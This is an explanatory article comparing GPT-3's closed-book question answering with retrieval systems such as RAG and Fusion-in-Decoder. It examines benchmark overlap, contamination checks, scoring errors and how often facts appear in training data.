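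About 30% of the answers were wrong even with the matching index. When a collection contains the right text, the retriever still has to find it and the generator has to use it. To see how much the retriever mattered, Lewis and colleagues replaced it with BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. On the development questions, which researchers use to tune a system before the final test, RAG-Sequence's score fell from 44.0 to 31.8 on Natural Questions and from 44.9 to 36.6 on WebQuestions.

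GPT-3 answered different questions, but judging by these numbers, the outcome of the original comparison depended on the retriever. With BM25, RAG would have been roughly level with GPT-3 on Natural Questions and behind it on WebQuestions.

### Two different TriviaQA tests

RAG has two TriviaQA scores, 11 points apart. OpenAI used the higher one, 68.0, which comes from the official test questions for the Wikipedia part of TriviaQA. The answers to these questions are hidden, so researchers have to submit their systems' output to a server. RAG-Sequence scored 56.8 on the set that most open-domain researchers use. That set consists of public development questions from the web part of TriviaQA and is the source of the 11,313 questions counted earlier.

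OpenAI was right to use the higher score, because GPT-3's 71.2 also comes from the Wikipedia test. Setting GPT-3's score beside the 56.8 would turn a lead of about 3 points into one of more than 14. (GPT-3's zero-shot and one-shot scores come from development questions, so the tie between its one-shot score and RAG, at 68.0 each, is less exact than it looks.)

Lewis and colleagues think the Wikipedia test is easier because its questions can be answered more readily from Wikipedia. The way Joshi and colleagues built the data supports this. They filtered the reading-comprehension version, which includes the Wikipedia test, so that the documents supplied with each question contain its answer. They did not filter the open-domain version. The filtering may have helped GPT-3 too, since its training text included Wikipedia, but OpenAI's table has no GPT-3 score on the open-domain set.

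The same mismatch affects an earlier comparison. Before the final revision of their paper, Roberts and colleagues wrote that T5 outperformed systems that look up knowledge when tested on WebQuestions and TriviaQA. For TriviaQA, their table compared T5's score of 60.5 on the Wikipedia test set with DPR's 57.9 on the open-domain test set. That 2.6-point lead means little, because RAG's score differs by 11 points between the two sets. The later abstract says only that T5 "performs competitively" with such systems.

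### A stronger retrieval system

GPT-3 kept its lead over retrieval on TriviaQA for about five weeks, until *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) described a system called Fusion-in-Decoder in July 2020. The system retrieves 100 passages, processes each one separately alongside the question, and then generates a single answer drawing on all of them at once. RAG instead calculates a probability for the answer from each passage and averages the results, so it has less opportunity to combine clues from different passages.

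| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA, hidden test | TriviaQA, open-domain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, few-shot | 29.9 | 71.2 | – |
| RAG-Sequence | 44.5 | 68.0 | 56.8 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, base | 48.2 | 77.1 | 65.0 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, large | 51.4 | 80.1 | 67.6 |

The larger version beat GPT-3 by 8.9 points on TriviaQA. The smaller one beat it by 5.9 points with a generator of 220 million parameters, about 1/800 the size of GPT-3. Izacard and Grave do not say which part of the hidden test they used, and the TriviaQA leaderboard has separate Wikipedia and web sections. But they list their results in the same column as the Wikipedia scores of RAG, T5 and GPT-3, so they very likely used the Wikipedia part too.

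Fusion-in-Decoder answered 80% of the quiz questions using Wikipedia passages, which it found with the same kind of retriever as RAG. RAG therefore probably lost points more because of how many passages it read and how it combined them than because Wikipedia lacked the answers. This means GPT-3's win over RAG is not good evidence that GPT-3's wider training text supplied many answers missing from Wikipedia. On the development questions, Izacard and Grave's smaller system gained 6 points on TriviaQA and 3.5 on Natural Questions when they increased the number of passages from 10 to 100.

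### What differs besides memory

Access to documents is only one of the differences behind RAG's 14.6-point lead over GPT-3 on Natural Questions. RAG also had training that GPT-3 did not. It learned from about 79,000 questions and answers in that dataset, and its retriever was trained separately to find the right passages. For WebQuestions, which has few training questions, Lewis and colleagues started from the model they had already fine-tuned on Natural Questions.

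GPT-3 has about 280 times as many parameters as RAG, but RAG also needs its index. Lewis and colleagues count 728 numbers for each of the 21 million passages, or 15.3 billion in total. The document encoder computes these numbers from the text, so they are not trained individually, but the system has to store them. The index first took up about 100 gigabytes of memory, and compression later reduced that to 36. GPT-3's weights would fill about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each.

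RAG also benefits from searching only Wikipedia, the source of the answers in Natural Questions. GPT-3 had to store what it could from Wikipedia along with the rest of its training text. RAG's index would be less useful for questions about local news or medical research.

Comparing RAG with T5-Large removes some of these differences, because the two are close in size and both were trained on Natural Questions. T5-Large scored 29.8 without documents, 14.7 points below RAG. The gap between RAG and GPT-3 is almost the same, because GPT-3's larger size and lack of fine-tuning happen to cancel out on this set. They do not cancel out on TriviaQA, where RAG beat T5-Large by 32 points but lost to GPT-3.

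Fusion-in-Decoder allows a closer comparison, because Izacard and Grave built it from the same T5 models that Roberts and colleagues had tested without documents. On Natural Questions, adding passages raised the score from 27.0 to 48.2 for the base model and from 29.8 to 51.4 for the large one, a gain of about 21 points at both sizes. On TriviaQA, the base model's score rose from 29.1 to 77.1. The two teams fine-tuned the models somewhat differently, but Izacard and Grave used only 90% of the training questions, so their advantage did not come from more training data.

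On Natural Questions, adding passages to a small T5 model helped far more than enlarging the model from 220 million to 11 billion parameters, which raised the closed-book score by only 7.5 points. The drawback is that the system may have to read 100 passages of up to 250 tokens each, or up to 25,000 tokens in total, to answer a ten-word question.

Izacard and Grave also compared the two approaches by memory use. Their 770-million-parameter system scored 44.1 on Natural Questions with BM25, a retriever that needs no training. T5-11B with salient span masking scored 36.6. They estimated that T5-11B's weights need roughly as much memory as the smaller model and its Wikipedia text combined. For questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, storing the text was a better use of that memory than adding 10 billion parameters.

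## What audits of the test questions change

The developers of T5 and RAG fine-tuned them on questions from the same sources as the test questions, and all three datasets separate training questions from test questions at random. No question appears word for word in both groups, but people often phrase the same question differently, so a fine-tuned system may have seen the answer to a test question. GPT-3 could have had a different advantage, because its training text might contain some of the test questions. Exact-match scoring can also reject correct answers from any system.

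### Paraphrases among the training questions

Lewis and colleagues measured how often a test question has a paraphrase in the training set. They took 1,000 random test questions from each dataset and gathered up to 50 training questions with similar answers for each. Three experts then looked among these for a paraphrase with the same answer. Two experts separately judged a sample of 100 questions and agreed 93% of the time.

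| Set | Test questions with a paraphrase in training (question overlap) | Test questions whose answer appears in training (answer overlap) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 71.7% |
| WebQuestions | 27.5% | 57.9% |

Of 100 overlapping pairs of test and training questions, 81 differed by only a word or two. For example, a test question and a training question both ask who played Pink in the film of *The Wall*, but only one mentions the band Pink Floyd. Some matches are looser. The experts paired a WebQuestions item about the last time the Mets won the World Series with one about when they won the pennant, a different title. Both have the same reference answer, so a model that has memorised the answer to one will get credit for the other.

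Lewis and colleagues tested how well a system could score using memorised questions alone. Their *nearest-neighbour* system finds the training question most similar to the test question and returns that question's answer. It scored 26.7 on Natural Questions, only 3.2 points below GPT-3, although it cannot give an answer that is missing from the training set. A simpler version, which needs no training and compares questions by the words they share, scored 22.2.

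A fine-tuned closed-book model can behave much the same way. In *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, BART answered 609 WebQuestions questions correctly, and 604 of those answers also appeared in the training set. The other five combined words from training answers and from the question. BART scored between 23% and 30% on the three usual datasets but 1.5% on SQuAD, where only about 1% of test questions have a paraphrase in training. SQuAD's questions normally come with a passage and can be obscure or unclear without it, so the lack of overlap is probably not the only reason for the low score.

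### Scores without the overlapping questions

Lewis and colleagues reported Natural Questions scores separately for three groups of questions: those with a paraphrase in the training data, those with only the answer in the training data, and those with neither.

| System | All questions | Question overlap | Answer overlap only | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
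| Fusion-in-Decoder, large | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B with salient span masking | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, closed-book | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

T5 beats RAG by 6.5 points on the questions with a paraphrase in training and loses heavily on the others. The overlap rates make it possible to estimate each system's score without the overlapping questions. About 32.5% of test questions have a paraphrase in training, 31.1% share only an answer, and 36.4% share neither. Without the first group, the scores are:

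RAG: (31.1 × 34.9 + 36.4 × 24.8) / 67.5 ≈ 29.5

T5: (31.1 × 22.2 + 36.4 × 9.4) / 67.5 ≈ 15.3

Without the overlapping questions, RAG's lead over T5 grows from 7.9 points to about 14. Scores calculated from the full test set are slightly higher, at 31.9 for RAG and 17.1 for T5, because the 1,000 annotated questions were a little harder than average, but the lead is about the same. By the same calculation, overlapping questions account for roughly 71% of T5's correct answers and 54% of RAG's.

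On Natural Questions, overlap makes a fine-tuned closed-book model look closer to an open-book one than it is. But on WebQuestions, the same calculation leaves RAG and T5 nearly level, at about 31 points each.

Linqing Liu later joined the same researchers for *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (2021), which sorted the questions differently. The paper broke each question into parts, such as its verb and the people or things it names. It separated questions that combine familiar parts in a new way from questions about something that never appears in the training questions. On Natural Questions, T5 scored 81.5 on questions that overlapped with the training questions, 17.5 on new combinations and 12.6 on new names. RAG scored 75.8, 30.4 and 37.7 on the same three groups.

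T5 did worst on the new names, whereas RAG, which can look up an unfamiliar name, did better on those than on new combinations. On new combinations, 63% of T5's answers appeared in the training data. Liu and colleagues found cases where closed-book models seemed to reuse the answer to a superficially similar training question.

### What overlap does to the comparison with GPT-3

GPT-3 could hardly benefit from overlap in the same way, since each prompt contained only 64 training questions. Lewis and colleagues found an average of 2.8 paraphrases for each overlapping question in Natural Questions, among about 79,000 training questions. If the 64 examples are drawn at random, only two or three of the 3,610 test questions should have a paraphrase in their prompt. The number is higher for WebQuestions, perhaps 10 to 30 out of 2,032, because it has fewer than 4,000 training questions. Even so,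 that could raise GPT-3's score by little more than a point.

However, GPT-3's 29.9 covers all of Natural Questions, while RAG's 29.5 covers only the harder part, so the two scores do not show a tie. Questions that several people ask tend to be about well-known facts, which a model is more likely to have learned from its original training text. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 came out before the overlap audit and does not break down the few-shot scores by overlap. But in *WebGPT* (2021), a GPT-3 fine-tuned on 256 TriviaQA questions scored 23 points higher on overlapping questions than on the rest. It can have seen very few of the paraphrases, so most of that gap probably reflects how much easier the overlapping questions are.

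If overlapping questions were easier for few-shot GPT-3 to a similar degree, it would score between about 22 (assuming the same difference in points) and 26 (assuming the same ratio) on the rest of Natural Questions. It would then be about 3 to 7 points behind RAG instead of 14.6, and well ahead of T5, which beat it on the full test. On the rest of WebQuestions, GPT-3 would score about 35 to 37 under the same assumptions, higher than both RAG and T5.

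Much of RAG's published lead over GPT-3 comes from test questions that overlap with its training questions. Fusion-in-Decoder, which has better retrieval, scores about 41 on Natural Questions without the overlapping questions, still at least 15 points above the estimate for GPT-3.

### Test questions in GPT-3's training text

OpenAI tried to keep test questions out of GPT-3's training text by searching for any run of 13 words that also appeared in a test or development set. It cut out each match along with 200 characters on either side, and dropped any document that this split into more than ten pieces. It ignored runs that matched more than ten documents. These runs were mostly common phrases or legal boilerplate. The filter failed on long documents such as books because of a bug that OpenAI discovered too late.

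OpenAI then checked whether the remaining matches had affected GPT-3's scores. It flagged every test question that shared a run of words with the training text. The required run was between 8 and 13 words, depending on the typical length of the items in each dataset.

| Set | Length of run | Flagged questions | Score on flagged | Score on the rest | Score on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 11 words | 52 of 3,610 | 32.7 | 29.8 | 29.9 |
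| WebQuestions | 8 words | 428 of 2,032 | 41.6 | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| TriviaQA | 10 words | 1,390 of 7,993 | 70.8 | 71.3 | 71.2 |

The TriviaQA row uses development questions, so its overall score only happens to equal the 71.2 on the hidden test.

The flagged questions could not have raised GPT-3's score on Natural Questions by much. It answered 17 of them correctly, and even if it did so only because they were in its training data, its score without that help would be 29.4. TriviaQA has many more flagged questions, but GPT-3 did slightly worse on them than on the others. If it had memorised leaked answers, it should have done better on the flagged questions.

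The flagged questions may have been harder, which could have hidden a benefit from memorisation. OpenAI acknowledged this but thought it unlikely, because the score gaps were close to zero on so many benchmarks and were no different for its small models, which have much less capacity to memorise.

A match doesn't necessarily give away an answer, either. When OpenAI inspected matches for three reading-comprehension tests, it found the source passages in the training text but not the questions with their answers. Training on such passages is legitimate for a closed-book test, because a model has to learn facts from somewhere. But if the training text includes a test question next to its answer, the model could reproduce the answer without connecting it to anything else in that text.

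### What word matching misses

A search for shared runs of words cannot find paraphrases. TriviaQA's test set includes the question "What is measured by a Hygrometer?" and its training set includes "what does a hygrometer measure?" The longest run they share is two words, "a hygrometer", so OpenAI's method would not match them. Lewis and colleagues found paraphrases for a third of TriviaQA's test questions among just 79,000 training questions, which came from trivia websites. GPT-3's training text, drawn largely from the web, could easily contain many more. OpenAI's check is therefore good evidence that copied questions did not raise scores much, but weak evidence about reworded ones.

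Later work confirms that this gap matters. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites experiments in which word matching missed paraphrased test items that still raised scores. It also points out that a model can memorise a test item without this changing its answer. Research reviewed in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that, on programming tasks, leaked question-answer pairs helped models much more if they were tested straight after their original training than if they were fine-tuned first. If the same is true of factual questions, leaks would have helped GPT-3 more than T5.

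Researchers still use OpenAI's method, and the amount of overlap they find varies widely. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) used it to compare 12 benchmarks with samples of four training collections. For nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of items matched in any sample, and the matches for the other three came from passages rather than answers. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), 175 of 450 logic questions shared a 13-word run with the training data. The researchers had assumed that the source of those questions was used only for testing, and had not checked it. Removing the matching questions changed individual models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points.

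Test questions also leak directly into training text. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that the training text of the OLMo 2 models included content from a website with questions and answers from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. When Gaperon's developers deliberately added whole test sets late in training, their models' scores changed substantially.

To find reworded test questions, *IronLLM* (2026) supplements word matching with a vector search like the one in RAG's retriever, and counts a match only if it asks for the same thing as the test item. It applies this search to its fine-tuning data, which is much smaller than the original training text. *Excess Separability* describes a method that doesn't require the training text. It compares the probability a model gives to a test's questions in their published order and in shuffled orders. If the published order is clearly more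 probable, that is evidence that the model trained on a copy of the test file, but this method would not reveal paraphrases scattered across quiz sites.

OpenAI has not released GPT-3's training text, so outside researchers cannot search it for paraphrases of the test questions. Any paraphrases in it would have raised GPT-3's scores and made closed-book answering look better than it was. The risk is greatest for TriviaQA, the one dataset where GPT-3 beat RAG, because TriviaQA's questions were already on public websites.

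### Correct answers that exact match rejects

Roberts and colleagues examined 150 of T5's answers to Natural Questions that exact-match scoring had marked wrong. Only 93 (62%) were really wrong. Another 20 differed from the reference only in wording, and 20 were correct answers missing from the reference list. For example, T5 got no credit for naming a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center as the place where the United States launches space shuttles, because the only accepted answer was "florida". The remaining 17 questions had no definite answer without more context, such as the date.

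After removing the unanswerable questions and counting the correct answers that exact match had missed, Roberts and colleagues estimated T5's score at 57.8, more than 20 points above its exact-match score. They expected open-book systems to have fewer correct answers marked wrong. These systems often copy answers from Wikipedia passages, where the annotators also found the reference answers, so the wording is more likely to match.

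Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) by checking 12 systems' answers to the same 301 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Two of the researchers, who could use a search engine, judged 1,490 different answers without knowing which system had produced them. They disagreed on 13.6%, and a third person settled those cases. The closed-book model was a version of InstructGPT, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions.

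| System | Exact match | Human judgement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6 | 71.4 | 58.8 |
| InstructGPT, few-shot (K = 64) | 33.9 | 75.8 | 41.9 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 58.8 | 12.9 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, base | 47.8 | 64.8 | 17.0 |
| EMDR², the best system by exact match | 53.2 | 73.1 | 19.9 |

Few-shot InstructGPT trailed the open-book system DPR by 12 points under exact match but led it by 17 under human judgement. Its 2.7-point lead over EMDR², another open-book system, is too small to mean much with only 301 questions. Still, exact match had clearly created most of the apparent gap between InstructGPT and the best retrieval systems of the time.

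About half of the correct answers that exact match had rejected meant the same as a reference answer. Another 15% were either more precise or less precise than the reference, such as "1960" instead of "July 4, 1960" for the date the fiftieth star was added to the American flag. About 21% answered questions with many possible answers. The rest involved ambiguous questions or wrong references, including one that gave the K'iche', a Maya people, as the largest ethnic group in Mexico.

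Neither study checked GPT-3's own answers, so the size of its correction is uncertain. T5 was right in about 27% of the cases that exact match rejected. If the same was true of GPT-3, its score on Natural Questions would rise from 29.9 to about 49. Few-shot InstructGPT was right in 63% of such cases, a rate that would raise GPT-3's score to about 74. However, InstructGPT's extra training may have changed both what it could recall and how it worded its answers. RAG would reach about 58 if its rejected answers were right as often as DPR's, so the correction could narrow RAG's lead or reverse it.

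TriviaQA scores need much less correction, as expected from the dataset's long lists of accepted answers. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared human judgement with a scorer that matches words. On Natural Questions, human judges scored Fusion-in-Decoder 10.5 points higher than the word-matching scorer did, and GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model, 19.6 points higher. On TriviaQA, the differences were only 0.5 and 1.6 points. Some of the difference between GPT-3's results on these two datasets may therefore come from the scoring.

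An AI judge can replace exact match, but it may accept wrong answers. In a study by Kamalloo and colleagues, human judges rejected 86 of zero-shot InstructGPT's answers, and 47 of these contained claims that the researchers could not trace to any source. InstructGPT accepted 30 of those 47 when used as the judge, and GPT-4 accepted nine. Long answers were the main problem because they gave InstructGPT more room to invent details.

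### Ambiguous questions and outdated answers

More careful scoring doesn't help if the reference answer is wrong or out of date. When T5 named James Brokenshire as secretary of state for Northern Ireland, exact match marked it wrong because the reference answer was his successor, Karen Bradley. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) found similar problems in WebQSP, a dataset derived from WebQuestions. WebQSP gives Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the answer to who is president of Peru "now", and "2005" as the answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis.

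TriviaQA has such problems too. *ECUAS$_n$* (2026) checked a sample by hand and removed questions with confusing typos, answers that had changed, or nonsensical references, which left 455 questions. One of the removed questions was about the last British man to reach a Grand Slam singles final.

AmbigQA, an earlier project, listed different readings of ambiguous questions in Natural Questions, with an answer for each. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) revised a sample of these annotations, correcting 73 wrong or outdated answers and adding 56 missing ones. It also reclassified 206 questions labelled ambiguous as unambiguous, because a single response could include all the listed answers without being wrong or misleading. These questions were clear enough but had several correct answers, and a fair scorer should accept any of them. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) reports further missing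 readings and factual errors, found while building a checked set of 100 questions, 96 of them from AmbigQA.

These flaws probably lowered GPT-3's score more than RAG's. RAG's fine-tuning included tens of thousands of examples of how annotators interpreted vague questions, and its copy of Wikipedia dated from December 2018, close to when Google was building Natural Questions. GPT-3 had 64 examples, and its training text mixed pages from many years. But retrieval does not remove the ambiguity. Liu and colleagues describe a question about the average salary of a member of Congress. The reference answer was $174,000, the figure for 2012, but the model answered $169,300, which was correct for 2008.

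## How often a fact appears in the training text

One likely reason GPT-3 can answer one question and not another is that some facts appear in the training text thousands of times and others only once or twice. Training adjusts the weights in a similar direction each time a fact appears. A rare fact, often called a *long-tail fact*, produces few of these adjustments, and later training on other text can overwrite them, as Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia explain in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026).

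Outside researchers cannot count how often a fact appears in GPT-3's training text, because that text is unreleased. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted this for other models whose training text is public.

### Counting the documents

Kandpal and colleagues give the example question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", whose answer is Florence. They counted the documents that mention both the poet and the city, and called these the relevant documents for the question. A search for the word "Dante" would also find documents about other people with that name, so they used *entity linking*, in which a program matches each name in a document to a database entry, such as the one for Dante Alighieri. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

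A document can mention both Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. To measure how often this happens, the researchers chose 300 TriviaQA questions and read one document that had been counted as relevant to each. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some useful information. The researchers describe this as a precision of about 60%, but a count of 1,000 probably includes only about 330 documents that give the answer. This error matters little when comparing 10 documents with 10,000, as long as the error rate is similar for rare and common facts.

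The counts leave out facts that never appear, because Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with no relevant documents. When a question named several people or things, they used the one that appeared most often with the answer, which raises some counts.

### From ten documents to ten thousand

The researchers tested two families of models. The BLOOM models, from the BigScience project, have 560 million to 176 billion parameters, and the GPT-Neo models, from the research group EleutherAI, have 125 million to 20 billion. Each prompt contained four solved examples, and the researchers scored answers by exact match.

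On TriviaQA, the accuracy of the largest BLOOM model rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of relevant documents in the training text increased from 10 to 10,000, or about 10 points for each tenfold increase. Accuracy on Natural Questions was lower but followed the same trend. On TriviaQA questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, so frequent exposure alone did not make a small model accurate.

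Kandpal and colleagues also tested GPT-3. They estimated how many relevant documents its training text contained by counting those in OpenWebText, a public collection built much like part of that text. The counts are rough, but the trend was the same. Many TriviaQA questions have between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents in the public collections, so GPT-3's high score on that set is weak evidence about its knowledge of rarer facts.

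Text that connects a question's two names, such as Dante and Florence, seems to matter more to a model's accuracy than the fame of either. Accuracy does rise with the number of documents that mention Dante alone or Florence alone. But Kandpal and colleagues found no such relationship among questions whose two names appear together in fewer than five documents.

Li found a similar pattern. Models gave the right name 73% of the time for subjects with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, but the right year, such as a founding date, only 47% of the time. For subjects with articles in five editions or fewer, the figures were much closer, at 30% and 26%. Thousands of documents may name a famous bridge, but few mention the year it opened.

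Kandpal and colleagues also checked whether questions about rare facts are harder to understand. They used Natural Questions items that five people had answered, and scored each person against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst. They had the Wikipedia page in front of them, so the comparison rules out confusing questions as the explanation but does not test how well people would remember the answers.

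*NanoKnow* reduces false matches by having a language model check whether each document actually answers the question. On Natural Questions, models with about 2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions with more than 50 confirmed documents as on those with one to five. One of these models correctly answered only 0.8% of the questions for which the search found no confirmed document.

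*NanoKnow* did not find the trend in its smallest models, which have 561 million parameters, and suggests that such models lack the capacity to memorise the facts. A simpler explanation is that these models could hardly do the task at all, since they scored only 2% to 3% even with the answer in the prompt.

The link between a fact's frequency and its recall also develops early in training. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared versions of OLMo, a model with public training text, from successive points in training. Even the early versions were more likely to recall common facts than rare ones, and the difference grew as training continued.

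### Popularity as a substitute

Most companies do not release their training text, so researchers often use popularity to estimate how common a fact is. For *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) generated 18,171 questions from databases of films, books, academic research and general knowledge. They ranked the subjects by votes or views where they could, and otherwise by measures such as the number of recorded facts. They then split the ranking into three groups with equal total popularity. Fewer than 5,000 films made up the two more popular groups, leaving 7.5 million in the third.

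GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, correctly answered 40.3% of questions about the most popular group, 33.4% about the middle group and 19.0% about the least popular. The prompt allowed models to reply "unsure", and GPT-4 gave no answer about half the time, so it may have stored some facts that it did not state.

Sun and colleagues also found that Meta's LLaMA models scored 18.2% with 33 billion parameters and 17.8% with 65 billion. They suggested that the amount of relevant training text matters more than size once a model is large enough. A 0.4-point difference between two models is weak evidence for this. In Li's larger study, accuracy kept rising well beyond 65 billion parameters, by about 16 points for each tenfold increase in size.

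Popularity is only a proxy for how often a fact appears in the training text, both here and in PopQA, another question set that uses popularity. A film can attract many votes even if few web pages mention who did its visual effects.

### Training again without the documents

Studies that count how often facts appear in the training text can show that accuracy rises with frequency, and they can test rival explanations one at a time. They cannot rule out every rival explanation, because common facts may also appear in clearer sentences or alongside more clues. To show that the documents cause the correct answers, researchers have to change the training text and train a model on it. Because this is expensive, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) makes no causal claims.

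Kandpal and colleagues ran such an experiment. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of web text. They then chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), deleted all documents relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the remaining text.

The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models scored about the same on questions that originally had few, because the first model's score was already low and had little room to fall. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the documents caused the correct answers about common facts, but much weaker evidence about rare facts. It also compares all of the documents with none of them, so it does not measure how much a tenfold increase in documents would help.

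Another complication is that the deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model trained for 30% fewer steps. Kandpal and colleagues therefore looked only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but shorter training could have lowered those scores too. They could have checked by deleting the same amount of unrelated text. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) includes a check of this kind using Persian text. Removing a similar amount of text left accuracy almost unchanged as long as the evidence for the facts remained. The setting is different, but this result makes shorter training an unlikely explanation for a large drop.

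Researchers can test the effect of frequency more directly with invented facts, because they control how often each one appears. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) made up 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and added them to the training text at different rates and in varied wording. Models that had never seen the facts scored at about chance on multiple-choice questions, and accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of times a fact appeared. This supports the view that more frequent appearances caused the higher accuracy that Kandpal and colleagues found, although recognising an answer in a list is easier than producing it.

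Gaber and colleagues also trained models on two languages at once. In a 360-million-parameter model trained on English and Arabic, an appearance of a fact in the other language helped only 0.9% as much as an appearance in the language of the question. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the figure was 5.9%. Kandpal and colleagues counted only English documents for BLOOM, which was trained on many languages, and these results suggest they missed little. But BLOOM's largest model is much bigger and may share more between languages.

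The number of documents that mention two things together is an incomplete measure of what a model can learn about them. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) altered such documents and repeated part of a model's training. Their results support a link between these documents and the facts a model learns, but the documents did not fully explain those facts.

The variety of phrasings also matters. Research reviewed in *Facts in Stats* (2025) found that models could answer questions about a fact only if they had seen it phrased in several ways, so a thousand copies of one sentence may help less than a few different sentences stating the same fact. The amount of other text matters too. *Hubble* (2025) compares models trained on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens with the same kind of inserted passages, and shows that the passages have less effect in the larger collection.

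### Putting the passage in the prompt

Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether GPT-Neo models could answer questions about rare facts when given the relevant text, the 300 words around the answer on the correct Wikipedia page. Accuracy rose sharply, especially for rare facts. The usual trend reversed, and the models did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, as people had.

The models could therefore understand these questions, so their closed-book failures must have come mostly from facts they had not stored or could not recall. Later research suggests that failure to recall stored facts is common.

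In practice, a system has to find the passage itself. When Kandpal and colleagues used BM25 to add the three best-matching Wikipedia paragraphs to the prompt, the models beat their closed-book scores at every frequency, again with the largest gains on rare facts. Frequency still had some effect, because BM25's success at finding a useful paragraph depended slightly on the number of relevant documents.

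If RAG and GPT-3 followed the same pattern, much of RAG's lead on Natural Questions came from questions about rarer facts. This is a guess, because neither team reported its scores by how often the facts appeared in the training text.

### A quintillion parameters

Without retrieval, the obvious ways to improve a model's accuracy on rare facts are to train it on more text or make it larger. Kandpal and colleagues expected more text to help only a little. If accuracy rises about 10 points with each tenfold increase in the number of documents about a fact, five times as many documents would add only 7 points. New sources also tend to cover the same facts as old ones. When the researchers ranked TriviaQA questions by document count, the rankings from two separately built collections had a correlation of 0.96.

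"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" plots BLOOM's accuracy against the logarithm of its parameter count, using only Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents in the training text. A straight line accounts for 98% of the variation. By extending that line, the paper concludes that BLOOM would need more than 10^18 (one quintillion) parameters to match the accuracy of people or of a strong retrieval system on these questions.

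In the introduction to their paper, the researchers instead give "one quadrillion" (10^15) as an example of the required size. They write in an appendix that the required size varies with the models and questions used. This might account for the difference, but they do not explain the discrepancy.

The thousandfold gap between the two figures is less surprising given how far the line extends beyond the data. The largest BLOOM model has about 300 times as many parameters as the smallest, and a model with 10^18 parameters would have more than 5 million times as many as the largest. Over that distance, a line 10% steeper would reach the target with about a quarter as many parameters, and a line 1.8 times as steep would reach it at 10^15.

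The line fits the BLOOM models closely, but that is not evidence that accuracy would keep rising at the same rate in models millions of times larger. All the BLOOM models come from one project and were trained on one collection of text, less than a third of which is English. A model of the same size trained mostly on English might have answered more of these questions.

Newer models show how far off this kind of estimate can be. On the second-hardest of Li's seven levels, models with public weights gained only 7.7 points for each tenfold increase in size. The largest, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 16.5% without step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%. Extending that trend from DeepSeek's score to GPT-5.5's would imply that GPT-5.5 has about 6 quintillion parameters, or 13 million terabytes at two bytes each. OpenAI has not disclosed the real number,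 but Li estimates from GPT-5.5's score across all levels that it is between 1.5 trillion and 15 trillion.

The way Li built the levels exaggerates the jump, because this level contains only questions that Kimi K2.5, one of the large public models, got wrong and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got right. The exact size of the error therefore means little. But slow gains followed by a steep climb fit an S-shaped curve, and extending a straight line from the slow part would greatly overestimate the model size needed.

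### Size and frequency in one formula

The S-shaped curve that Smith and colleagues fitted to models' scholarly references combines the size of a model with how common the topic is:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly publications. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

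Each model had to list ten references per topic. The topics ranged from "energy", with 8.6 million works in the catalogue, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. A program called SourceVerify checked details such as the title, authors and year, and a language model judged whether each reference was relevant. One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four tested it against human ratings. Its results matched 94% of those ratings, and it never marked an invented reference as real.

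The formula explains 60% of the variation in reference quality (R² = 0.599). Model size alone accounts for 42 percentage points, and topic frequency adds the other 18. The researchers fitted the formula to 16 models but also looked at topic frequency in a wider group of 38, including some whose size is secret. In 37 of the 38, references tended to be better on topics with more publications.

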